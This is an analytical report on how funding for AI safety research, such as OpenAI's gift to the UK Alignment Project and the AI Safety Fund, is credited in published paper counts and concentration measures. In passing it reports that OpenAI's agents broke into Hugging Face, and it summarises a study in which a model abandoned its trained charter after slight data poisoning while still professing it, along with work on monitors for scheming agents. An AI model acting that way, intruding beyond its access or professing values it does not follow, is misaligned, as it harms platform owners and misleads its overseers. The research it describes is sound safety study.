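### What a fifth of the money pays for

OpenAI's share of the fund is easy to calculate:

- share of the money: £5.6 million ÷ £27 million = 20.7 percent
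- average grant: £27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000
- equivalent number of projects: £5.6 million ÷ £450,000 = 12.4

OpenAI therefore gave enough for 12 or 13 average projects, but nobody outside the fund can say which ones. Suppose UK AISI ranked the proposals and funded them in order until the money ran out. Without OpenAI's gift, it would have stopped after 47 or 48 projects, so the gift would have made the last dozen possible, and the higher-ranked projects would have received grants anyway. But UK AISI has not published a ranking, and because several new backers joined at once, the last dozen could equally be credited to Microsoft and the others.

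The alternative is to split the credit by share of money, which gives OpenAI 0.207 of every project. The total is still 12.4 projects, so this works well for measuring how much research OpenAI paid for. It is a poor guide to OpenAI's effect on any single paper, because a mathematician whose proposal ranked first would have received the same grant without OpenAI. The two methods could also give different totals if we count papers instead of projects, since the last dozen projects may produce more or fewer papers per project than the rest.

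The 20.7 percent figure depends on the accuracy of the £27 million total. The fund offers cloud computing from AWS as well as cash. If the total includes computing at list price, OpenAI's share of the cash is higher than 20.7 percent. The companies' combined share is also above 20.7 percent, because the other three gave something, but there is not enough information to say by how much.

Some of the money can be traced to particular projects. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that two of its researchers each received $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for a year's work under the Alignment Project. The money came through a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which also supported two projects in Toronto. If Canadian money covered all four projects, OpenAI must have paid for some of the other 56. UK AISI could show who paid for the rest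 by publishing the funder of each grant, since its funding agreements already name one or more funders.

Universities may not mention the companies either. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, credits the AI Security Institute with choosing the department's researchers' projects and names none of the fund's other backers. That is a fair account of who selected the projects, but someone using such notices to list company-funded research would miss them.

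There may be no second round. In February the British government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that one would open in the summer. By mid-August, UK AISI had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Papers from the first round will keep appearing for some time, because UK AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months.

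### A paper with no company's name on it

One early paper from the fund, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tests a method in which developers train a model on documents describing how it should behave before they teach it with examples, hoping it will behave well in situations the examples don't cover. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained an open model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews, followed by 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one.

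When the two choices later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it still endorsed it in conversation. The researchers conclude that public evidence does not yet show that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful systems. They tested few kinds of model, mostly with a single training run per condition, and expect that frontier labs have better methods.

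Five of the paper's six authors list Arcadia Impact as their affiliation, and the sixth lists Resolution. A fractional count therefore credits Arcadia Impact with 0.83 of the paper and gives AI companies no credit. The acknowledged funders are the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of MATS.

OpenAI's credit by share of money is the Alignment Project's share of the paper's funding multiplied by OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project. The paper doesn't list how much each funder gave, so the table shows three possibilities. It assumes that the grant came from the common pool and that the two named funders paid for everything.

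| Alignment Project's share of the paper's funding | OpenAI | Alignment Project's other backers | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

OpenAI's credit is small in every case. Anthropic's credit is included in the third column and can't be separated out. Counting only the funders named in the paper would credit the Alignment Project's whole share to the fund or to the British government, and overstate how much of the money was public.

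The paper is also modest evidence that company backing did not lead to favourable results. Baines and colleagues tested an approach that Anthropic's staff and fellows have promoted, including in *Model Spec Midtraining*, which came out of the fellowship. But this is only one paper, and the funders may not have minded the result. OpenAI's researchers had already reported that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after later training.

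### The AI Safety Fund's change of manager

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies and from philanthropists, including the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

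The Forum has not published how much each backer gave, so the companies' shares can't be calculated the way OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project can. There is no reason to think the eight named backers gave equal amounts, so crediting each of the four companies with an eighth of the money, or half in total, would be a guess. The Forum also names the philanthropists only as examples, so there may be more than eight backers. An accurate count would record these grants as a mixture of company and charitable money and leave the companies' shares blank.

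The fund was meant to support research independent of the companies, and a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, calls Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over and now manages the fund.

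The change matters because many of the grantees study the kinds of system the companies sell. A group that finds an embarrassing fault in a company's model may now have to ask that company's trade association for its next grant. In December 2025 the Forum announced grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

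Meridian still had some ties to the companies, though. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported in 2023 that its advisory committee would include representatives of AI companies alongside outside experts and grant specialists. The fund approached the researchers who received its first grants rather than holding an open competition. It also supported research only on deployed models, so it would not have paid for a study of an unreleased model even if a company had granted access.

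It is unclear who chose the 11 grantees. Applications for what the Frontier Model Forum described as the most recent call for proposals closed in January 2025, five months before Meridian announced that it was shutting down. The call's topics match those of the December grants, so Meridian may have done much of the selection. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but does not name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. Those grants will be a better test of its independence, because the Forum will have managed the whole process.

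Grants made before and after the handover would look the same in a count by funder, because the same backers supplied the money. To record the difference, a dataset would need to list who selected each project as well as who paid for it.

### Charities that depend on AI shares

Company money is even harder to identify when it belongs to a shareholder. Coefficient Giving has given $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, that is about equal to the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

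According to the same article, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news outlet Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went ahead with their planned stock market listings. The listings would make it easier for shareholders and staff to sell their shares and give away the proceeds.

That figure covers giving to every cause, and most of it would presumably not go to AI safety. But even 1 percent would be $400 million a year, or 11 times the grant to Redwood. The figure is a projection, not pledged money, and Berger may have some incentive to be optimistic, since his organisation could end up advising the new donors.

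Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This describes projected funding better than the funding Redwood already has. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among Redwood's backers. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune came mostly from Facebook. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, so some of the wealth behind these funders is already in AI shares. But nothing in Stan's article shows that those shares paid for Redwood's grant.

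A count of company spending should leave out employees' personal gifts. If an Anthropic employee sells $1 million of shares and gives the money to MATS, Anthropic has spent nothing on the gift and had no say in where it went. Anthropic did finance the gift indirectly by paying her in shares, but employers do the same for anyone who donates part of a salary, and nobody credits them with those donations. If Anthropic matched her gift, its $1 million would be company spending. The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case because it both holds shares in OpenAI and controls it. Its grants should be counted with the company's when measuring independence from the labs.

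Shareholders' gifts can still create a conflict of interest. If a foundation had $1 billion, 40 percent of it in Anthropic shares, and a grantee's report caused the share price to fall by 10 percent, the foundation would lose $40 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave Redwood. Its staff might never let this affect their decisions, but the grantee would also know about the foundation's stake. A foundation that had sold its shares before making the grant would have no such stake, even if all its money originally came from Anthropic. A listing could therefore make philanthropy less dependent on AI companies, provided that donors sell their shares.

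## How published counts of safety papers treat this work

Several researchers have published counts of AI safety papers since 2024, and these almost never credit a company for research it only paid for. If Yu Meng and a student wrote a paper with their OpenAI grant, most counts would credit it to the University of Virginia or leave it out. The treatment of fellows' papers is less predictable. One count could credit the debate paper to MATS, another could credit it partly to Anthropic, and a third could leave it out.

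### Counts that rely on company websites

Delaney and colleagues made the earliest of these counts, in September 2024, and it is now mainly of historical interest. They looked for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if one of the companies had published it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and counted each one in full.

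The first-author test excludes many papers by fellows. It would exclude the debate paper, because its first author, Akbir Khan, listed University College London as his affiliation. The website test can still count such papers. Anthropic announced the circuit-tracing library on its research site, so the rule would probably have counted the paper about it as Anthropic's if the paper had come out in time, even though its first author listed the University of Amsterdam. A company could therefore raise its total by posting more of its fellows' papers. Meng's paper would fail the first-author test and would count as OpenAI's only if OpenAI posted it.

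The rule may also have affected the advice Delaney's team gave funders. They found only one paper on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave in order to study the problem. They found none on controlling AI systems that their developers don't trust. They warned that work on model organisms might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

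But Anthropic's staff were already supervising outsiders' work on related subjects in 2024, including hidden backdoors and how to manage AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Some of this work probably came out after July, so the rule explains only part of the gap. Still, a funder would have been wrong to conclude from the zero that the companies had no interest in control.

The count also missed papers for more ordinary reasons. A coding error left some out of the first version, which the team corrected on 25 September. One reader reported that an automated version of the data lacked about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. The method could not capture research that a company kept private or shared in a form other than a paper.

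*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) relies on company websites even more heavily. It measures the safety share of each company's own output, not the company's share of the field's safety research. The sample has 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged each item from its title alone. The safety share appeared to rise at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but it fell steadily at Anthropic. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

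Anthropic's safety output may have fallen less than the count indicates. The count left out the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, where much of its safety research appears instead of on the main site. *Subliminal Learning*, one of the fellows' projects, is an example. When a reader pointed out the omission, the count's author accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

Adding the blog would raise Anthropic's safety share partly through work by people it doesn't employ, because the blog's index doesn't label fellows' papers. The comparison between companies is also unreliable. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which lowers its safety share, and all three companies don't publish most of their research on making models more capable, which raises their shares.

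### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors instead of giving it all to one organisation. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025.

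Their main table covers all research on generative AI, not only safety. The companies' share is 30 percent of the papers, or 1,527 ÷ (1,527 + 3,578), and 60 percent of the citations by the same calculation. The table below adds the safety papers, with and without the adjustment for authorship.

| Measure | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI, papers (fractional) | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
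| All generative AI, citations (fractional) | 119,845 | 78,858 | 60% |
| Safety and reliability, papers (fractional) | 255 | 438 | 37% |
| Safety and reliability, papers (unadjusted) | 383 | 795 | 33% |

The 60 percent figure describes generative AI as a whole, so it's easy to misapply to safety research. For safety, the study reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, but it doesn't give the totals needed to calculate a share.

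Citation totals can also depend on a handful of papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, written only by OpenAI authors, had about 13,000 citations. The dataset seems to contain only an earlier version, with no citations recorded. Including the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700 and the companies' share from 60 to 63 percent.

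The study combines Google DeepMind with the rest of Google, which gives Google 969 papers, or 63 percent of the companies' total. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. Together the three account for 21 percent of all papers in the study and 48 percent of the citations.

Dividing credit for each paper among its authors raises the companies' share of safety research in this count from 33 to 37 percent, even though their staff often join papers led by others. The adjustment cuts the universities' total by 45 percent and the companies' by only 33 percent, so company authors made up a larger part of the papers they appeared on than university authors did of theirs. Mentoring may still have been common, since the sample could easily have missed papers that company staff only mentored, especially at Anthropic.

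Most of the data came from OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, but it held no papers from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues filled the gap with papers from the company's website and from the dataset that Delaney's team had built. If a fellow and an Anthropic mentor wrote a paper that appeared in neither source, Anthropic's part of it would probably go uncounted. A similar paper with a Google DeepMind mentor could enter the data through OpenAlex even if nobody at the company had posted it.

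Counting only 11 institutions causes a subtler problem, because it would make a field with many fellows at nonprofits look more corporate than it is. Suppose the debate paper is in the sample. Anthropic would get 0.40 of it under the study's rule for authors with two affiliations. The other 0.60 would not be counted, because UCL, MATS and Speechmatics are not among the 11. Anthropic would therefore get all the credit the study counted for a paper on which most of the authors worked elsewhere. The shares in the table only compare these 11 institutions with each other.

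Grant-funded papers have the opposite effect. The three largest recipients in the list of OpenAI's superalignment grants, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, received $2.4 million of the $4.9 million. Papers funded by that money would count as academic if their authors worked only at those universities, so OpenAI's grants could increase the universities' share. Meng's paper wouldn't count for either side, because Virginia isn't in the sample. The data end in March 2025, about a year after the grants began, so they can't include many grant-funded papers, but an updated version of the study would include more.

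### Who leads papers at the main conferences

The fullest evidence on fellowships comes from a conference tracker released in 2026. It covers every paper in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 through ICML 2026. It classes 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety. There were 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in the first two conferences of 2026, so recent papers dominate the totals.

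The tracker works in three steps:

- A language model reads each title and abstract and decides whether the paper is about safety or belongs to a neighbouring subject, such as fairness.
- A program searches the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders.
- A language model checks whether each match is an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, then picks the organisation that it presumes led the work.

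About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text have a confirmed link to someone on the list. The list can't include ordinary universities, because far more papers would have matched if it did. The other 1,700 or so presumably come mostly from university researchers with no connection to a safety organisation.

The share of papers with no link to a listed organisation or funder is growing. Of the 954 papers available for 2026, only 150, or 16 percent, have such a link, compared with about 34 percent for 2019 to 2025 if the total for those years is 600. The safety organisations and frontier labs are publishing more papers each year, but other researchers have increased their output much faster.

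In the ranking by lead organisation, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. When papers are counted by any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. OpenAI and Anthropic can't have led more than 42 papers each, because Google DeepMind ranked third among lead organisations. If every paper a lab led also has an author from that lab, these counts suggest that someone else led about 65 of Google DeepMind's papers, at least 32 of OpenAI's and at least 9 of Anthropic's.

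| Lab | Papers with any affiliation | Papers it led | Papers others led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 42 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 74 | At most 42 | At least 32 |
| Anthropic | 51 | At most 42 | At least 9 |

Outsiders led about 61 percent of the papers with a Google DeepMind author. The tracker's compilers attribute this to lab researchers co-writing and mentoring work that others lead. That is surely right in general, but the figures don't separate co-writing from mentoring. A professor with a part-time job at Google and a Google employee who mentors a MATS fellow would affect the totals in the same way.

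### How the tracker treats fellowships

The tracker counts a company as the lead only when the company's own authors lead the paper, so a single Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers isn't enough. The rule for fellowships is much looser. A fellowship counts as the host organisation even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

The debate paper won an award at ICML in 2024, so it falls within the tracker's sample. Khan led the project from UCL, which is probably not on the tracker's list. MATS is on the list and appears on the paper's first page, so it would very likely be counted as the lead organisation. In the any-affiliation count, Anthropic, MATS and any other listed organisation on the first page would each get one paper. A paper like *Thought Anchors*, which had mentors from Google DeepMind and acknowledges MATS, would also be credited to MATS if one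 of these conferences accepted it.

This rule is reasonable because fellows often list their universities, so a count based on first pages alone would credit their papers to institutions that had little to do with the research. But the rule makes the 48 papers hard to interpret, because it names MATS as the leader of all of them, which describes who hosted the research better than who directed it intellectually.

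Anthropic's own fellowship is a harder case, because the company rule and the fellowship rule can both apply to the same paper. Suppose a fellow who lists Amsterdam as their affiliation is first author of a paper with two Anthropic mentors. Anthropic might not count as the lead under the company rule, since its employees are listed last. Under the fellowship rule, the Anthropic Fellows Program would count as the lead even if only the acknowledgement mentioned it.

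The tracker's write-up lists the Anthropic Fellows Program as a host fellowship but does not specify whether the program's papers count toward Anthropic's total or form a separate entry. Anyone who uses the ranking should first check the published data to find out. Counting the papers toward Anthropic's total would credit the company with work by people who were never employees, whereas Google DeepMind gets no such credit for the MATS fellows its staff supervise. With a separate entry, the ranking would understate how much research Anthropic paid for and supervised.

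Some papers, such as *The Assistant Axis*, also belong to two fellowships. Each paper can have only one lead organisation, so the language model would have to choose between the two fellowships, and the rule for fellowships doesn't make clear how.

### Where the tracker's totals are unreliable

The tracker's compilers acknowledge that they were deliberately lenient when choosing lead organisations outside industry. They therefore credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, but did not credit Anthropic or Google DeepMind with similar papers. Mila is only four papers ahead of Google DeepMind, so if five of Mila's papers would fail the stricter test used for companies, Google DeepMind would rank ahead under that test. The order of the top three is therefore weak evidence about who leads the most safety research.

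The compilers also estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. If they missed the same proportion for every lab, the true any-affiliation totals would be about 119 for Google DeepMind, 82 for OpenAI and 57 for Anthropic, and the order would not change. They may have missed a larger share of fellowships, because their program searches only the first acknowledgements section it finds and can miss a thank-you in an appendix. A company's name is usually on the first page, where the program is more likely to find it.

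The restriction to main conference papers probably matters more than either problem. It excludes research that appears only on blogs, preprints that no conference has accepted, and workshop papers such as the one on circuit-tracing. MATS reports more than 215 publications, over four times its 48 in the tracker. Part of the difference comes from papers that another organisation led, but much of it must come from work outside these conferences.

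The missing papers are unlikely to be a random selection. The tracker lists only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, although both are among the subjects Anthropic offers its fellows. The tracker gives each paper only one subject label, so some work on control may be under monitoring or another label. Even so, the two subjects are probably more common in fellows' research as a whole than at the conferences.

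A grant-funded paper would be treated differently. Meng's paper would not count toward OpenAI's total in either ranking, but the program could record OpenAI as a funder if it found the acknowledgement. The tracker is the only one of these counts that systematically looks for funders. The funders ranked in its write-up are all charities: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8.

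Open Philanthropy's total is probably too low, because Open Philanthropy also provides nearly all of MATS's money and fellows may thank only MATS in their papers. If none of the 48 papers that MATS led mentioned Open Philanthropy, counting them would raise its total to 168. Company money in shared funds is even harder to detect, since papers like *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* don't name the companies behind the fund.

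### Broader and narrower samples

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific research around the world, draws the boundaries of the field quite differently. Its page on safety lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, which ETO puts at 21 percent of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles in the whole field. The conference tracker has 585 for the same years, or roughly one for every hundred.

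ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the three largest producers of AI safety research, with Carnegie Mellon first for highly cited articles. Neither MATS nor Anthropic is in the top three, which is unsurprising in such a large sample. A few hundred papers by fellows could double a nonprofit's output in the tracker but would hardly change ETO's total of 56,000 papers.

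ETO counts a paper for a country if any author is affiliated with an organisation there, so the circuit-tracing paper would count once for the United States and once for the Netherlands. If ETO counts organisations the same way, a fellow's paper would count for the lab whenever a mentor was an author, and a grantee's paper would count only for the university.

*What holds AI safety together?* covers only 200 papers, which doctoral students in the social sciences chose by hand from reading lists and landmark works. The papers date from 2015 to 2025 and have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To study who works with whom, the students linked institutions whose researchers had written papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but elite universities had the most central positions in the network. The students concluded that the labs are surprisingly insular.

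Fellowships could explain some of that result. If a fellow lists her university and her mentor lists Anthropic, the paper links Anthropic to the university, even if the university took no part in the project. If she lists only MATS, the university gets no link. After a reader raised the problem, the students agreed they might have credited universities with work that fellows did in close contact with industry. They plan to check how many researchers with several affiliations are mentors or have held fellowships.

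This matters because authors whose affiliations differ between papers connect much of the network. They are less than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the top quarter, ranked by how often they connect others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career, so fellowships can't explain the whole pattern.

The sample is also too small to show how insular the labs are. When the students published their results, MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as in their whole sample. Adding papers from MATS and similar programmes could make the labs look much less insular, because mentors would connect the labs to dozens of outside institutions.

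### Support for outside research in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to recording a company's own research separately from its support for outsiders. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator is a company's published safety research, and another is its support for outside research through mentoring, money and access to models.

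But the panel grades the two together, as part of an area called "existential safety" that also includes the company's strategy for extreme risks and its monitoring of models used internally. Each reviewer gives a company one grade for the whole area and decides how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, and Google DeepMind a D. The results don't show whether a fellowship programme raised a company's grade, or by how much. It may have had no effect, since the grading scale describes strategies, safeguards and research plans, but not support for outsiders.

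The evidence for the first indicator includes a count of papers since 2023:

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 |

Anthropic ranks first in the Index but last of the three in the conference tracker's any-affiliation count, where Google DeepMind has more than twice as many papers. Much of the difference comes from which papers each count includes. The Index covers research relevant to extreme risks wherever it appears, while the tracker covers only three conferences but goes back to 2019. Anthropic publishes a lot of its research on its own websites, so it does better in a count that includes work published outside conferences.

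The totals probably also depend on how outside collaborators are treated. The Future of Life Institute built its list on one that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his project AI Lab Watch, and extended it from July 2025 to May 2026. When Stein-Perlman released an early version, he said he had no principled policy on collaborations between labs and outsiders, including MATS fellows, and mostly ignored them, which he considered a serious weakness. If he kept to that approach, the totals leave out many papers that fellows wrote with lab mentors.

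Anthropic would lose the most from such a rule, given its claim that fellowships and similar programmes had recently led to a majority of its Alignment Science team's papers. But the newer entries may follow a different rule. The rise from 11 papers in 2024 to 20 in 2025 could reflect more work by Anthropic's staff, or it could include papers by the first fellows, who started in March 2025. If the list includes fellows' papers, Anthropic could get credit for both the papers and the programme that produced them.

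The Future of Life Institute describes the evidence on outside support in words rather than scoring it. For Anthropic, it lists the fellowship, mentoring at MATS and free API credits, usually worth $1,000. For OpenAI, it lists mentoring at MATS, API credits and the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. This is the only place in these counts where that gift clearly helps OpenAI. The reviewers might give it some weight, but it does not add to OpenAI's count of 28 papers.

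The list omits at least one important program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI announced in April, almost two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The Index also lists a Google DeepMind fund for outside safety research worth $5 million to $15 million a year, but the link leads to a third-party grants directory, so the entry needs checking. If the fund is that large, it would be worth at least two thirds of OpenAI's gift every year, and no count of papers by affiliation would show it.

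## How the counting rule changes measured concentration

The published counts differ in their samples, dates and definitions as well as in how they assign credit, so comparing them doesn't show how much the counting rule alone matters. One can isolate its effect by changing only the rule in an invented field.

### A field of 100 papers

Suppose researchers publish 100 safety papers in a year. Lab A's staff write 12 of them, Lab B's write 10 and Lab C's write 8. Another 35 institutions write two papers each, or 70 in total. Ten of those institutions wrote their two papers with money from a lab. Lab A paid for 10 of these 20 papers, Lab B for 6 and Lab C for 4. For simplicity, each paper's authors all come from one institution, and each funded paper has one funder.

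There are four plausible ways to credit the 20 funded papers:

- to the institutions whose researchers wrote them;
- to the labs that paid for them;
- half to the institution and half to the lab;
- to a single host programme, such as MATS, if all the authors were its fellows.

The table shows the results. The last column, 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, is the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce the same index.

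| Credit for the 20 papers | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Labs' joint share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30% | 0.045 | 22 |
| Funders | 22 | 16 | 12 | 50% | 0.098 | 10 |
| Half to each | 17 | 13 | 10 | 40% | 0.067 | 15 |
| One host programme | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30% | 0.081 | 12 |

The index comes from these sums:

- institutions: 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.08² + 35 × 0.02² = 0.0448
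- funders: 0.22² + 0.16² + 0.12² + 25 × 0.02² = 0.0984
- half to each: 0.17² + 0.13² + 0.10² + 25 × 0.02² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.0668
- one host programme: 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.08² + 0.20² + 25 × 0.02² = 0.0808

Crediting funders instead of institutions raises the labs' share by two thirds and more than doubles the index. The index also depends on which lab paid. If Lab A had funded all 20 papers, the labs' combined share would still be 50 percent, but the index would be 0.129.

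Under the host rule, the index nearly doubles, from 0.045 to 0.081, although the labs' share stays the same. The rule moves credit for 20 papers, two from each of ten small institutions, to a single host programme, which becomes the largest organisation in the field. The top-three share also rises, from 30 to 42 percent, because the host replaces Lab C in the top three. The credit has moved from universities to a nonprofit, but someone who saw only these two measures could easily conclude that the labs had become more dominant.

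That result also depends on there being only one host. If four programmes had each hosted the work for five papers, the index would be 0.051, barely higher than under the institution rule.

### How many outside papers labs really fund

Nobody knows what share of outside safety papers the labs fund, and the 29 percent assumed for the invented field (20 of 70) may be too high. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searched the acknowledgements of papers by purely academic authors at three large conferences from 2015 to 2019. Roughly 15 to 20 percent of those papers mentioned a company. At that rate, companies would have supported 11 to 14 of the 70 papers, and crediting funders would raise the labs' share to 41–44 percent instead of 50.

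Even that may overstate the effect, because the search covered all kinds of companies and an acknowledgement could be for something as small as a donated processor. But fellowships for safety researchers hardly existed in 2019, so the rate in safety research could now be higher.

Lab employees who mentor outside papers can also raise the labs' share without any change in funding. Suppose each of the 20 papers had one author from the lab that paid for it. In an any-affiliation count, the labs would then get credit for 50 of the 100 papers, which is 42 percent of the 120 total credits.

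In natural language processing research, the choice of counting rule can change industry's measured share of papers about tenfold. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65 percent of papers had at least one author from industry, but only 2.68 percent had authors from industry alone. A fractional count would give a figure between the two.

### What counts as the whole field

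A share also depends on the total number of papers in the field. The conference tracker has real data for testing this. Its any-affiliation totals for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 232, but this counts a paper twice if it has authors from two of the labs, so there are at most 232 separate papers.

| Denominator | Papers | Labs' share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers in the tracker | 2,328 | 10% |
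| Papers linked to a tracked organisation or funder | About 600 | 39% |

Both rows count the same lab papers, yet the labs' share is almost four times as high in the second. Changing the attribution rule could not have had such a large effect here. Even if the labs had secretly funded all 368 other papers linked to a tracked organisation or funder, a funder count would credit them with only 600 of the 2,328 papers, or 26 percent. To reach 39 percent, they would also have to have funded about 300 papers with no known link to any safety organisation.

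The 10 percent figure is the better measure of the labs' part in safety research at these conferences. The 39 percent figure is partly a result of how the tracker's compilers chose their 600 papers. They included every paper on which they detected a lab author, but included a university's paper only if it also had a link to a listed organisation or funder. The 39 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of how often the labs appear in the specialised safety community, but it leaves out most of the academics who work on the same problems.

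ETO's deliberately broad definition of safety reduces the labs' share much further. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, Google has 363 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the top ten companies, and the tenth, Baidu, has 76. The three labs therefore have at most about 1 percent of ETO's roughly 56,000 articles. Even the ten organisations with the most articles, which include Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and MIT, account for no more than 8 percent. However, ETO's database may miss papers that companies publish only on their own websites.

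Other counts of the field fall between these extremes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. The tracker has 1,320 at three of those conferences for the same years. If the labs had written none of the additional papers, using Silva's total would cut their share by about 40 percent. The real reduction would be smaller, since the labs surely publish at some of the other seven conferences.

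*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. Dividing the tracker's 232 by that 4,000 would be a mistake because the larger database includes papers that no conference accepted. Some of those come from the labs, so the labs' total would have to include them too.

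The labs' measured share also depends on the period. Only 16 percent of the tracker's safety papers from 2026 are linked to a listed organisation or funder, compared with about 34 percent for earlier years. If the labs had written 39 percent of the linked papers in both periods, their share of all safety papers would have fallen from 13 to 6 percent, even if they had published more each year.

### Why the index needs a complete list

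The choice of which organisations to count can change the Herfindahl index even more than any of the four rules did. Suppose a study of the invented field includes only the three labs and eight of the other institutions. Its sample has 46 papers, and the labs wrote 30 of them. The labs' share rises from 30 to 65 percent and the index from 0.045 to 0.161, although every paper still counts for the institution that wrote it.

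Some of the increase is unavoidable, because an index of a few organisations can never be close to zero. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) measures concentration among 12 units, mostly countries. It gives the lowest possible score as 833 points, or 0.083, which occurs when all 12 have equal shares. For 11 organisations, the minimum is 0.091, twice the index for the full invented field. Indexes from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

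The tracker cannot provide an index for the whole field because it has no figures for ordinary universities. Treating all the unlinked papers as the work of one "other" organisation would be a serious error. In the invented field, merging the 35 small institutions this way would raise the index from 0.045 to 0.52, wrongly making the field look like a near monopoly.

### Where an author worked, and when

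Fellows who change jobs before a paper comes out can also shift credit to their new institution. The University of Edinburgh suggests naming the new institution in a footnote, and Cambridge University Press prefers the acknowledgements, but some authors may still list it as their affiliation.

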